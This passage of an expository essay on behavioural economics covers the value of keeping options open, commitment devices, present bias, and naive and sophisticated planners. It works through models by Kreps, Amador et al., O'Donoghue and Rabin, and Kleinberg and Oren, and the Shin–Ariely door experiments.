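Someone who knows what she wants can value a menu by a single item on it. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, describe a buyer who wants one model of camera and regards every shop that stocks it as equally good. If she were unsure which of two models she would want, she might prefer a shop that stocked both.

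Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who think a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and who may think two menus combined better than either alone. Under mild further conditions, such a person ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu *M* by

*V*(*M*) = Σₛ max *U*(*x*, *s*),

where *U*(*x*, *s*) is the value of option *x* if she turns out to have taste *s*. For each taste she takes the best option in *M*, and then she adds up the results.

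Suppose she has to choose now what a restaurant will offer her at a dinner several months away. She may be in the mood for fish or for steak. The figures below already allow for how likely each mood is.

| Dish | In the mood for fish | In the mood for steak |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 5 | 2 |
| Steak | 1 | 4 |

A menu with only fish is worth 5 + 2 = 7, one with only steak is worth 1 + 4 = 5, and one with both is worth 5 + 4 = 9. If she were certain of her later taste, she could not value the menu with both above each single-dish menu, so we can infer from her ranking that she is uncertain.

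In Kreps's formula, *U*(*x*, *s*) both determines what a person will choose when she has taste *s* and measures how good that choice is by her present standards. She wants her later taste satisfied, whatever it turns out to be, so her best-use value and her predicted-use value are the same, and a larger menu is never worse. A naive planner who was unsure of her tastes would rank menus the same way, so a preference for larger menus is not evidence that a person will use them well.

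Kreps's formula doesn't settle which tastes the person has in mind. Suppose she is choosing among menus made up from three dishes and prefers longer menus to shorter ones. She might think that she will have one favourite and be indifferent between the other two, or that she will rank all three. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show that both lists of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. They remove the ambiguity by letting menus include lotteries, such as a coin toss between fish and steak. Adding a coin toss to a menu may be valuable under only one of the lists. If the person also doesn't mind whether she may choose by lottery among the items on a menu, only one list fits her preferences, provided that under each taste she values a lottery by the average value of its results.

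Their other change was to drop the assumption that a larger menu is never worse. With a standard independence condition added, the value of a menu becomes

*V*(*M*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ max *U*(*x*, *s*),

where the weight *w*ₛ can be positive or negative. If a taste has a negative weight, the person thinks, by her present standards, that it is bad for the menu to cater well to that taste. Gul and Pesendorfer's hamburger eater is a special case, with her craving as the only taste of negative weight.

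Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone stocking up on snacks who might later crave something sweet or something salty. Suppose a menu with only a healthy snack is worth 10 to her, and adding a sweet snack and adding a salty snack each lower this by 4. Then the healthy snack with one of the others is worth 6, but all three together are worth 2. Combining two menus can thus produce a menu worse than either, which Gul and Pesendorfer's model rules out.

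Dekel and colleagues use the list of tastes partly to model contingencies that a person cannot name. She may want a longer menu because she suspects that something relevant will come up but cannot say what. But her preferences over menus do not reveal how likely she thinks each taste is, because a mild liking that she will probably have can affect those preferences as much as a strong one that she probably won't.

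The theory also leaves out the familiar case of a sophisticated planner who knows exactly what will tempt her and always gives in. Dekel and colleagues assume that small changes to a menu never make its value jump, but for this planner, a slight improvement in the tempting option can reverse her later choice and make the menu much worse.

### Waiting to find out

People also keep options open because they expect to learn more about the world. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced quasi-option value in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In its example, a government can either preserve a forest or clear it for farming. If the government preserves the forest now, it can still clear it later, but it cannot undo the clearing.

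Suppose the forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second it will be worth 100 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 10 if not, with equal chances. Farmland would be worth 30 in the first period and 50 in the second. If the government had to decide once and for all today, clearing the forest would be worth 80 and preserving it would be worth 20 + 55 = 75, so it should clear. If it waits, it gets 20 in the first period and finds out what the forest is worth. It can then preserve the forest if it is worth 100 and clear it otherwise, so waiting is worth

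20 + ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 95.

This is 15 more than the best it could do by deciding now, and 15 is the quasi-option value.

The calculation assumes that the government will use the information well. The OECD describes the value of waiting as what one gets by waiting "and then choosing the best option in period 1", which is a best-use value. But by then the farmers may be so powerful that the government will clear the forest whatever it has learned. If the chance of this is *r*, there is a chance of *r*/2 that the government will destroy a forest worth 100 to get farmland worth 50. Waiting is then worth 95 − 25*r*, and clearing the forest today is better if *r* is above 0.6.

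The OECD also says that waiting is always better than committing to preserve the forest forever, as long as farming might turn out to be worth more, because a government that waits can still preserve the forest later. But the government might not preserve it. If *r* is above 0.8, waiting is worth less than the 75 that permanent protection would secure, so a conservationist who could get a binding law passed today should prefer the law.

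It is less clear how much quasi-option value matters in practice. According to the OECD, one study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three quarters of what respondents would pay for the improvement.

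### Studying or going to a party

Both reasons can apply to the same decision. A student has a ticket for a party on Friday, the night before an exam. By then she will know whether she still needs to study. The probability that she will need to is 0.8, and the probability that she will have mastered the material and could enjoy the party without worrying is 0.2.

| On Friday | Probability | Studying | Party |
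|---|---|---|---|
| She needs to study | 0.8 | 10 | 4 |
| She has mastered the material | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

On Monday she can bind herself to study by giving the ticket away. This has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because there is a 20% chance that studying will be of no use to her.

If she keeps the ticket, she will certainly go to the party when that is better. When studying is better, she may go anyway. Let *t* be the chance that she gives in. Keeping the ticket is then worth

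0.8 × [10(1 − *t*) + 4*t*] + 0.2 × 10 = 10 − 4.8*t*.

| Chance of giving in, *t* | Value of keeping the ticket | Gain over binding herself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 5.2 | −2.8 |

She should keep the ticket only if *t* is below 2/4.8, or about 0.42. A naive planner would keep it whatever *t* is, because the best-use value of her menu is always 10. A sophisticated planner would value the menu at 10 − 4.8*t*, using her own estimate of *t*, which may be mistaken.

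If she never gives in, she can predict on Monday that she will probably not use the ticket, and four times out of five she won't. Keeping it is still worth up to 2. Her prediction is a reason against keeping it only to the extent that she expects to use it on the wrong Fridays.

The highest acceptable *t* depends on the chance *p* that she will have mastered the material. Keeping the ticket gives her an expected gain of 10*p* and an expected loss of 6(1 − *p*)*t*. She should therefore keep it only if *t* is below about 0.19 when *p* is 0.1, or below about 0.71 when *p* is 0.3. If *p* is above 0.375, she should keep the ticket even if she is sure to go to the party whether or not she has mastered the material, because the party is then better on average than studying.

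Present bias can explain why she gives in. She enjoys the party on Friday, while the benefit of studying comes later. On a Friday when she needs to study, she compares 4 for the party with 10β for studying, so she goes if β is below 0.4. If β never changed, *t* would be either 0 or 1. A value in between means that her bias varies from Friday to Friday and she cannot tell on Monday how strong it will be.

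### Binding oneself in part

Instead of giving the ticket away for good or leaving herself free to use it, the student could give it to a friend who will return it only if she has mastered the material. If the friend could tell whether she had, this would secure the full 10. But the friend may have to rely on her word, and if she were tempted on Friday, she would say she had mastered the material even if she hadn't.

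A penalty can work even when nobody can check. Suppose she arranges to lose something worth 4 to her if she goes to the party. When she needs to study, she then has no reason to go, because the penalty cancels all her enjoyment. When she has mastered the material, the party is still worth 10 − 4 = 6 to her, so she goes. The arrangement is worth 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, which is better than giving the ticket away and, if *t* is above one sixth, better than keeping it without a penalty. If she knew that β would be 0.3, a penalty slightly above 1 would be enough, because the party would be worth 4 to her and studying 3. The arrangement would then be worth almost 9.8.

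The penalty separates the two kinds of Friday because she wants to go much more when she has a good reason. Its drawback is that she pays it only when she is right to go. Savers face a similar penalty when they withdraw money early from banks and retirement accounts. Ambrus and Egorov's *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* shows that such penalties can be part of the best contract for a saver, even though paying them is a waste from her point of view when she signs it. The paper cites evidence that much early withdrawal comes from sudden needs for cash.

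Checking may be possible but burdensome. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared consider someone who knows more than the person setting the rules but is biased towards doing too much. If the burden of an audit is small enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. She may choose freely up to the limit, and when the limit holds her back enough, she can ask for an audit and be allowed whatever it shows to be right. The student's friend might agree to test her on the material. If a test lowers the student's payoff by *a*, she will ask for one only when she would pass, so the arrangement is worth 10 − 0.2*a*. This is better than the penalty of 4 if *a* is below 4.

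### A minimum level of saving

The student can only go to the party or stay at home, but a saver can choose any amount, so she can rule out some amounts and leave the others open. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask which amounts she should rule out. She has a fixed sum to divide between spending *c* in one period and savings *k*, which she will spend in the next. Beforehand, she wants to maximise the expected value of

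θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*),

where θ measures how much she will need the money in the first period. She learns θ only when that period arrives, and nobody else can observe it. By then she is present-biased and maximises θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*). If β were 1, she should leave herself completely free. If θ were known in advance, she should fix the amount in advance.

The difficulty is that her bias affects her spending just as a greater need would. Maximising θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*) leads to the same choice as maximising (θ/β)*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), so when her need is θ she spends as an unbiased person would if her need were θ/β. Suppose β is 0.8 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. When her need is 1, she spends like an unbiased person with a need of 1.25. A rule against spending that much would keep her from spending the right amount when her need really was 1.25. But when her need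 is above 1.2, she wants to spend more than the greatest possible need of 1.5 would justify, so letting her spend more as her need rises from 1.2 to 1.5 would only let her overspend.

Amador and colleagues prove that under the best rule she always spends and saves the same amounts whenever her need is above some level, and that this level is lower than the point at which her spending becomes impossible to justify. A minimum level of saving has this effect, because she can save as much as she likes above the minimum, and when her need is great she saves exactly the minimum.

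In the example, suppose she has 100 and her enjoyment is logarithmic in both periods. The best minimum is then 44.4.

| Need, θ | Best saving by her original standards | Saving if she is free | Saving with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 1.25 | 44.4 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 34.8 | 44.4 |

The minimum makes her save more than she otherwise would whenever her need is between 1 and 1.5. Her average need in those cases is 1.25, and 44.4 is what she would originally have wanted to save with that need. The rule makes her save more than she should when her need is 1.5. She still saves too little when her need is small, because a minimum high enough to prevent this would do more harm when her need is greater.

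We can measure the cost of each arrangement by the share of her money that she would give up to save the ideal amount every time. This is about 1.1 per cent if she fixes her saving at 50 in advance, 0.6 per cent if she leaves herself free, and 0.4 per cent if she sets the minimum. With this mild bias, she does better by leaving herself free than by binding herself completely, but she does best by binding herself in part.

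A stronger bias calls for a higher minimum. If β is 0.6, the best minimum rises to 48.3, and it constrains her whenever her need is above about 0.64. If β is 0.5 or less, she should fix her saving at 50, because the benefit of letting her act on what she knows about her need would no longer outweigh the harm from her bias.

A minimum is not always the best possible rule. Let *F*(θ) be the probability that her need is at most θ, and let *f*(θ) be the corresponding density, which measures how common needs close to θ are. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum with complete freedom above it is optimal if and only if

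*F*(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the level at which the minimum starts to hold her back. The condition is always met if greater needs are at least as common as smaller ones, as in the example. Otherwise, greater needs must not become rare too quickly. With β at 0.8, a rise of 1 per cent in need may reduce the density by at most about 6 per cent. The closer β is to 1, the steeper the fall can be, so simple minimums are especially likely to be best for people whose bias is modest.

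To see why the condition matters, suppose she also forbids herself a small range of amounts above the minimum. When she would have saved an amount in that range, she now has to save a little more or a little less. By her original standards, she gains when she saves more and loses when she saves less. If small needs are much more common than slightly greater ones, she will usually save more, so forbidding the range helps her and a minimum alone cannot be the best rule. The best rule may then even require her to waste some money. Amador and colleagues find that this can happen when there are three possible levels of need and the middle one is rare. If she has to waste money only at that level, she loses little on average, and the waste makes it less attractive to claim a need she doesn't have.

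They extend the analysis to people who can resist temptation, but only with effort, and find a similar condition for when a minimum is best. When a minimum is best, the saver can impose it herself, without a government or a pension scheme, by putting 44.4 into an account that she cannot touch until the second period and keeping the remaining 55.6 where she can spend it. This works if the account pays the same interest as her other savings.

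## What a wrong forecast of one's own conduct does to the value of an option

The saver who locks away 44.4 has chosen the right minimum only if her β is 0.8. If she believed it was 1, she would lock away nothing. Any sophisticated planner can make this kind of mistake, because she relies on forecasts of her own choices that may be wrong.

### Errors on either side of 0.6

Suppose that Procrastinate's true probability of writing the review if she accepts is *p*, and that she forecasts it to be *q*. As before, accepting is better if *p* is above 0.6, but she must rely on her forecast, so she accepts if *q* is above 0.6. Her error leads her to choose the worse option only if one of *p* and *q* is above 0.6 and the other is below it.

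| Forecast, *q* | True probability, *p* | What she does | Average result | Best she could do | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Accepts | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Declines | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Accepts | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The first two forecasts are equally far from the truth, but she loses more from the first because 0.3 is further from 0.6 than 0.8 is. She can lose at most 6 through overconfidence, when she is certain to fail, and at most 4 through pessimism, when she is certain to succeed. A small error can do only a little harm here, because if *p* and *q* are on opposite sides of 0.6, *p* is closer to 0.6 than to *q*, so she never loses more than ten times the size of her error.

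The threshold for *p* changes if failing to review has different consequences. If a second reader would step in late, accepting and not reviewing is worth 5, so accepting is better when *p* is above 0.2. All three forecasts in the table would then lead her to accept, and she would be right each time.

The third error stops being harmless if Procrastinate has to give something up to accept. With a forecast of 0.9, she thinks accepting is worth 3 more than declining, although it is worth only 1 more. If she had to give up 2 to accept, she would do so and end up with 5 instead of 6.

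### What each kind of error teaches

If students keep asking her for reviews, an overconfident Procrastinate will keep accepting and will see herself fail. Suppose she holds her forecast of 0.8 as firmly as if she had already accepted ten requests and written eight reviews. Her true probability of writing a review is 0.3, so after seven more requests she will on average have written about two more, bringing her record to roughly 10 out of 17. This is just below the 0.6 threshold, so she starts to decline, having lost about 21 by then.

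Suppose Procrastinate is pessimistic: she puts the probability that she would write a review she agreed to write at 0.3, when it is really 0.8. She declines every request. She loses only 2 each time, but she never finds out whether she would have written the reviews she declined. After eleven requests she has lost 22, and her experience has given her no reason to change.

She needs a low-risk way to test herself. If a second reader steps in late, even she would value accepting at 6.5, so she will accept and discover that she is more reliable than she thought. She might also accept in the original case as an experiment, if she expects enough further requests to make the information worth having.

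An overconfident person has evidence that her forecasts fail, but she may not learn from it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, suspect that people learn slowly from such failures and don't apply the lesson to other situations. Someone might admit that she has poor self-control in general and still underestimate the problem each time it comes up. Kleinberg and colleagues cite Stefano DellaVigna's survey, which covers several lines of evidence that most people are too optimistic about their own bias. If experience reliably corrected overconfidence but not pessimism, we would expect to find mostly pessimists.

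### Underestimating one's own bias

Most people who are wrong about themselves are not completely naive. A partially naive person foresees that her later choices will depart from her plan, but underestimates by how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe her with two numbers. The first, β, is the weight she actually gives the future when she decides what to do now. The second, β̂, is the weight she believes she will give it when she makes her later choices, and it lies between β and 1. If β̂ equals β she is sophisticated, and if it equals 1 she is naive. She predicts her later choices by working backwards, as a sophisticated planner whose bias is β̂ would.

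Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, applies this to a person who has to write a work report on one of four Saturdays. Writing it lowers her utility by 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the Saturday. Her true present-bias parameter, β, is one half.

| What she believes β will be | When she writes the report | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to just under 0.615 | Second Saturday | 5 |
| 0.615 to just under 0.625 | First Saturday | 3 |
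| 0.625 to 1 | Fourth Saturday | 13 |

An error of up to 0.1 makes no difference, and a slightly larger one can help her. If she believes that β will be 0.62, she expects that she would write on the third Saturday if she got that far, because 8 is less than 0.62 × 13. She also expects that she would wait on the second Saturday, because 5 is more than 0.62 × 8. Waiting on the first Saturday therefore seems to lead to a loss of 8, which she discounts to 4, so she prefers to write at once for 3. If she believes that β will be 0.63, she expects to write on the second Saturday, so she waits on the first. When the second Saturday comes, she waits again because she wrongly expects to write on the third.

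Sarver proves that in any fixed problem of this kind, a person whose error is small enough will behave exactly like a sophisticated planner. But he also shows that any error, however small, is disastrous in at least one problem. These results are consistent because the threshold for a small enough error depends on the problem.

The 52-week task from the discussion of naive planners, in which the cost rises by 10 per cent a week and β is 0.9, shows that a small error about β can be as harmful as complete naivety. Suppose the agent believes that β is 0.91. She predicts that she will do the task next week, because waiting a further week would multiply the cost by 1.1, and 0.91 × 1.1 is slightly more than 1. But this week she waits, because her true β is 0.9 and 0.9 × 1.1 is less than 1. She reasons the same way every week until the last, when she does the task at a cost of about 129, just as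 a completely naive agent would. If she had believed that β was 0.909, she would have done it at a cost of 1.1, like a sophisticated agent.

### A better option, and nothing done

Wrong forecasts can do even more harm when a person has to choose which task to do as well as when. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, each task takes effort in the period when she does it and yields a benefit in every later period. She can do only one task, once, and has no deadline.

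A woman keeps her savings in a poor account. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 0.8, but she believes that her β will be 1 in every later period. With this δ, a benefit of 1 in every later period is worth 4 in total before she applies β. She could transfer the money at no cost to a better account that brings her 22 a period, which is worth 4 × 22 = 88 before she applies β. Transferring it now is worth 0.6 × 88 = 52.8 to her. Planning to transfer it next period is worth only 0.8 times as much, so she does it immediately.

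Now she can also search for the best account available, which takes effort equivalent to losing 40 and brings 40 a period. Searching now is worth 0.6 × 160 − 40 = 56 to her, more than the transfer. But planning to search next period is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × (160 − 40) = 57.6, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every period, so she never searches or makes the transfer.

By her long-run standards, which leave out β, the new option raises the value of the best option on her menu from 88 to 120, but what she actually gets falls from 88 to nothing. She chooses which task to aim for by comparing their long-run values, but whether she starts today depends mainly on how the immediate effort compares with the benefit she would lose by waiting one period. She would never postpone the transfer, since it takes no effort, but she has ruled it out because she means to do the better task.

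This person is completely naive, but she would behave the same way if she believed β was 0.63. If she knew it was 0.6, she would search in the first or second period. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that adding options never makes a sophisticated person do nothing if she would otherwise have done something. If a person is even slightly naive, then for any menu from which she would have chosen a task, there is some further task that would make her do nothing if it were added.

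More important tasks are not always safer. The table below shows what happens if the benefits of both tasks are halved or doubled.

| Benefits per period (transfer, search) | Transfer now | Search now | Best plan for next period | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 20 | 26.4 | 8 | 21.1 | Transfers immediately |
| 22, 40 | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 | Nothing |
| 44, 80 | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 | Searches immediately |

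When little is at stake, someone who wrongly predicts her own conduct settles for an easy transfer of her savings. When more is at stake, she plans to find a better option, but she doesn't act on that plan until the stakes are higher still. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this may help explain why many people never plan their retirement savings. They imagine someone with $10,000 in an account that pays 1 per cent. She could easily move it to one that pays 6 per cent, but she keeps intending to look for one that pays 6.2 per cent. Over 30 years, her money would grow to about $13,500 at 1 per cent, $57,400 at 6 per cent and $60,800 at 6.2 per cent.

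### How to tell that a forecast was wrong

An observer who sees only that this woman does nothing cannot tell whether she misjudged herself or doesn't care about the money. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, therefore compare how a person ranks menus beforehand with what she later chooses from them. Suppose she would rather commit to option *x* than to option *y*. If she strictly prefers a menu with both to a menu with only *y*, this suggests that she expects to choose *x*, and she was wrong if she then chooses *y*.

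On their definition, a sophisticated person prefers the menu with both exactly when she would in fact choose *x*. A naive person prefers it in all those cases and may also prefer it when she would choose *y*, so sophistication is a limiting case of naivety. A pessimist, who would choose *x* but sees no point in having it available, fits neither definition. An observer could discover her mistake only by making *x* available to her anyway.

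We can apply the test to the person choosing a restaurant for lunch. She expects to resist the hamburger with some effort, so she assigns a value of 6 to the restaurant that serves both meals and 4 to one that serves only hamburgers. If she orders the vegetarian dish, she counts as sophisticated. If her craving turns out to be 8 instead of the 5 she expected, she eats the hamburger and counts as naive.

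An earlier test, which the same economists published with Yves Le Yaouanq in 2018, compares a menu with a commitment to whatever the person will choose from it. A sophisticated person should be indifferent between the two. That holds for Strotz's planner, but someone who finds temptation tiring would rather have the vegetarian dish where there are no hamburgers, even if she correctly predicts that she would order it with hamburgers on the menu.

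The newer test also has limits. It assumes that the person's later choice is not random, and Ahn and colleagues argue that no definition of naivety can deal satisfactorily with both random choice and self-control. The student who kept her party ticket in case she had mastered the material would usually leave it unused, without having made any mistake. Someone who values freedom for its own sake might prefer a menu with both options even though she knows she will choose *y*, and the test would wrongly count her as naive. So paying for an option and then not taking it is evidence of a bad forecast only if the person had no other reason to want it.

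### When others write the menu

Strotz's planner has no self-control, so at lunch she eats whatever appeals to her most. The restaurant that serves both dishes is worth 10 to her if the vegetarian dish will appeal slightly more, and 4 if the hamburger will. A tiny error in predicting her tastes can therefore make her overvalue the restaurant by 6.

Such errors matter less for the person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. If her craving is below 7, she resists the hamburger, and lunch is worth 11 minus the craving. If it is above 7, she gives in, and lunch is worth 4. At 7, resisting takes so much effort that it leaves her no better off than giving in, so the value of lunch does not jump there. Ahn and colleagues use this model for choices over an unlimited number of periods partly because even a little self-control removes the jumps that make Strotz's model hard to work with.

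Near-ties might be rare if nobody arranged them, but *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (2010), by Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi, shows that lenders have a reason to choose loan terms that create them. In the paper's model, a person takes out a loan and repays it over two later periods. When the first repayment is due, she gives the burden of the second a weight of β.

Suppose β is 0.8 and she believes it is 0.81. A lender offers her two ways to repay: a burden of 10 in the first period or 12.4 in the second. She expects to repay in the first period, because 0.81 × 12.4 is slightly more than 10. When the time comes, she defers, because 0.8 × 12.4 is slightly less than 10. By her original standards, deferring leaves her 2.4 worse off.

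A more accurate forecast does not protect her from loss unless it is exactly right. If she believed that β was 0.801, the lender could set the deferred burden at 12.49, and she would lose 2.49. The loss approaches 2.5 as her error shrinks toward zero.

Competition between lenders doesn't solve the problem. Lenders compete by improving the terms a naive borrower expects to use, and make up the money on the terms she will actually use. She also borrows too much, because the loan looks cheaper than it is. Heidhues and Kőszegi think many credit cards and subprime mortgages work like this, since they are cheap for people who repay quickly and impose large penalties on people who fall behind. If the law forbade large penalties for deferring small amounts, a slightly naive borrower would misjudge her repayments only slightly, and in the basic version of their model sophisticated borrowers would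 lose nothing.

A borrower who overestimates her bias suffers no harm in this model. She will depart from the repayment plan she expected to follow only for one that is at least as good by her original standards, so a lender cannot profit from her error. She can also ask for a contract with a single repayment schedule, which leaves her nothing to choose later. By contrast, Procrastinate's pessimism did harm because she could protect herself against failure only by giving up the chance to succeed.

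### How much each planner can lose

These examples involve only a few kinds of choice. To compare planners across projects with any structure, *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a network of points, or stages of progress, joined by one-way links, each of which is a step with a cost. The agent has to get from the start to the goal. At each point she finds the route with the lowest total cost, counting the next step in full and later steps at β times their cost. She takes the first step and then plans again.

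In one of their examples, β is one half and there are three routes:

| Route | Cost of each step | Total | How it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Second | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Third | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The second and third routes share their first step. A naive agent starts on the second route. After one step, the rest of that route looks to her like 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of the third looks like 2 + 8 = 10, so she switches. She pays 26 in total, although she could have paid 20 and never intended to pay more than 24.

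Kleinberg and Oren prove that a naive agent can suffer exponential losses, as in the 52-week task, only if the project contains a long series of stages, each with its own way to finish the project and a way to move on to the next stage instead.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than *b* times the minimum, where *b* is 1/β, by working back from the goal. They assume that the bound holds from every point she could reach next. She scores each possible step as *b* times its own cost plus the actual cost of what she will do afterwards, and takes the step with the lowest score. The first step of the cheapest route scores at most *b* times the total cost of that route, because by this assumption her later cost is at most *b* times the minimum. The step she chooses scores no more than this, and her actual cost is no more than its score. So the bound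 holds from her present point too.

The proof depends on her correctly predicting what she will pay afterwards. Now suppose she wrongly believes that her bias is *b′*.

| Her belief about her bias | Most she can pay, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| She has none (naive) | Exponentially more |
| Too small (*b′* below *b*) | Exponentially more |
| Correct | *b* times as much |
| Too large (*b′* above *b*) | *b′* times as much |

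The pessimist is safer than the optimist because she never pays more than she expects to. If her true *b* is 2 and she believes it is 3, she pays at most three times the minimum. If she believes it is 1.9, no such limit applies, whatever the size of the project.

These are worst cases, and in some projects a naive agent may do better than a sophisticated one. Suppose *b* is 2, so that an agent counts present costs double. She can pay 100 now and then finish at the next step for 1 or a step after that for 1.9, or she can pay nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive agent counts the 100 as 200, expects to pay 1 more, and prefers this to 201.8. At the next step she counts the 1 as 2, so she waits and pays 1.9, for a total of 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay and counts the same route as 201.9, so she chooses the other one and pays 201.8.

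### When it helps to remove an option

Kleinberg and Oren also consider people who can give up, such as a student who has to complete two projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, which a β of one half reduces to 8, so she will carry on only while the remaining effort seems to her to be 8 or less.

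In the first week she does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week, she counts the effort of following this plan as 4 + 2 = 6 and the effort of leaving both projects to the last week as 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she leaves them. In the last week the two projects would take an effort of 9, and she drops the course. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of the second week, she does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes. A sophisticated student would not need the deadline, because she would see in the second week that she would not do both projects in the third.

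Sophisticated agents can benefit from losing an option when they are collecting rewards. In the version of the 52-week task with rewards, the sophisticated agent took a reward of 1 in the first week. Suppose she can no longer take the reward in week 51. In week 50 she now compares that week's reward with one that is 21 per cent larger two weeks later, and the later one is worth more to her even after she multiplies it by her weight of 0.9. She would therefore wait in week 50, and in every earlier week too. Removing that one option raises her reward from 1 to about 129.

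Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In any network with *n* points, where *n* is greater than *b*, and for any number *k* above 2, one can guarantee a sophisticated agent at least 1/*n*ᵏ of the best possible reward by removing at most a fraction 2/*k* of the links. This may still be very little, but without removing links she may get an exponentially small share. Penalty fees are an alternative to removing options. According to *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017), they are at least as powerful in such networks, and an efficient algorithm can come within a factor of two of the best solution.

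Removing an option can also do harm, even if the agent would never have taken it. Kleinberg and Oren compare one such case to learning the violin. In figures that fit their example, starting takes 4 units of effort. A beginner can then train seriously, which takes 11 units and then 1, or learn at an easier pace, which takes 5 and then 9. Either way the reward is worth 21, and β is one half, so she will continue only while the remaining effort seems to her to be 10.5 or less.

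At the start, serious training looks like 4 + 6 = 10, so she begins. Once she has begun, it looks like 11.5, which is too much. The easier course looks like 9.5, so she takes that and finishes, having given up 18 for something worth 21. If only the easier course had been available, it would have looked like 4 + 7 = 11 at the start, and she would never have started the violin. The option of serious training is valuable to her only because she wrongly believes she will go through with it. A sophisticated agent never needs such an option, since Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if she will follow a route to the goal when other routes are open, she will also follow it when it is the only one.

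## How people treat options they will not use

A study of how people value an option would ideally measure what they give up for it, what they expect to do with it and what they actually do. Few studies measure all three. Some record what people pay and what they do, while others compare what people predict they will do with what they do.

### Doors that shrink

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with a fixed number of clicks and three rooms, each behind its own door. A click inside a room paid a few cents, drawn at random from that room's range of payoffs. A click on a door moved the player to another room and paid nothing. The doors never changed for some players, but for others every click made the two unused doors narrower by a fifteenth, and a door disappeared for good after 15 clicks without a visit. One click on a shrinking door restored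 it to full size.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, so the best strategy was to pick any room and stay there. Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average if the doors were permanent and 16.70 times if they could vanish. Keeping all three doors open throughout would have taken nearly 20 switches. Switching cost players with permanent doors 8 per cent of their possible earnings, and players whose doors could vanish 14 per cent.

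Even in the last ten clicks, the players with shrinking doors switched more often than the others, 1.27 times compared with 0.75. These players did not know the payoffs at the start, so they had a good reason to keep rooms available while they were still learning, but that reason should have faded by then.

A second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, tested the effect of information. Some players had 50 unpaid practice clicks first. Others learned that all three rooms had the same average and saw a graph of the payoffs. Both groups switched less than players who got neither, but Shin and Ariely found that neither the practice nor the information significantly changed the effect of the shrinking doors. Players stopped visiting their least favourite room after about 10 clicks when the doors were permanent, but kept visiting it until about the 27th click when the doors shrank.

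Perhaps players overlooked what they lost by switching, since a wasted click is less noticeable than a payment. In a third experiment, with 86 people, some players also lost 3 cents each time they switched. Shrinking doors still raised the average number of switches from 5.36 to 13.26. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of switching, but the payoffs they list for this experiment average 10 cents a click, so the charge would have raised the cost by less than a third.

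The last experiment, with 91 people, tested whether players did this because they valued flexibility or because they disliked watching an option disappear. Some players could bring back a vanished door whenever they wanted, either free or for a fee. A player who can bring a door back for free loses no flexibility when it vanishes.

| What happens to an unused door | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
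| It stays | 6.06 |
| It vanishes for good | 12.76 |
| It vanishes but returns free | 10.38 |
| It vanishes but returns for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| It vanishes but returns for 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who could reopen doors at no charge behaved more like players who lost doors permanently than like players whose doors stayed available. Shin and Ariely conclude that loss aversion explains more of the behaviour than a wish for flexibility. The result also counts against the explanation that players valued freedom for its own sake, because those who could reopen doors at no charge had as much freedom as those whose doors stayed available. However, only 58 people played the three versions with reopening, so the lack of a clear difference between free reopening and reopening for 30 cents is weak evidence that players ignored the fee.

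The rooms in this experiment had different averages (2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents), so players had a reason to abandon the worst one. But nobody asked them whether they expected to go back to it, so they may have paid to keep a room they knew they would never use, or one they thought they might still want. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, treat a variant of the game as a problem of when to stop exploring, in which players weigh what they might still discover against what they already know pays well. Players also have to learn three sets of payoffs while watching the doors, so some may have found it easier to keep every room open than to work out which they could safely lose.

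### Gym memberships

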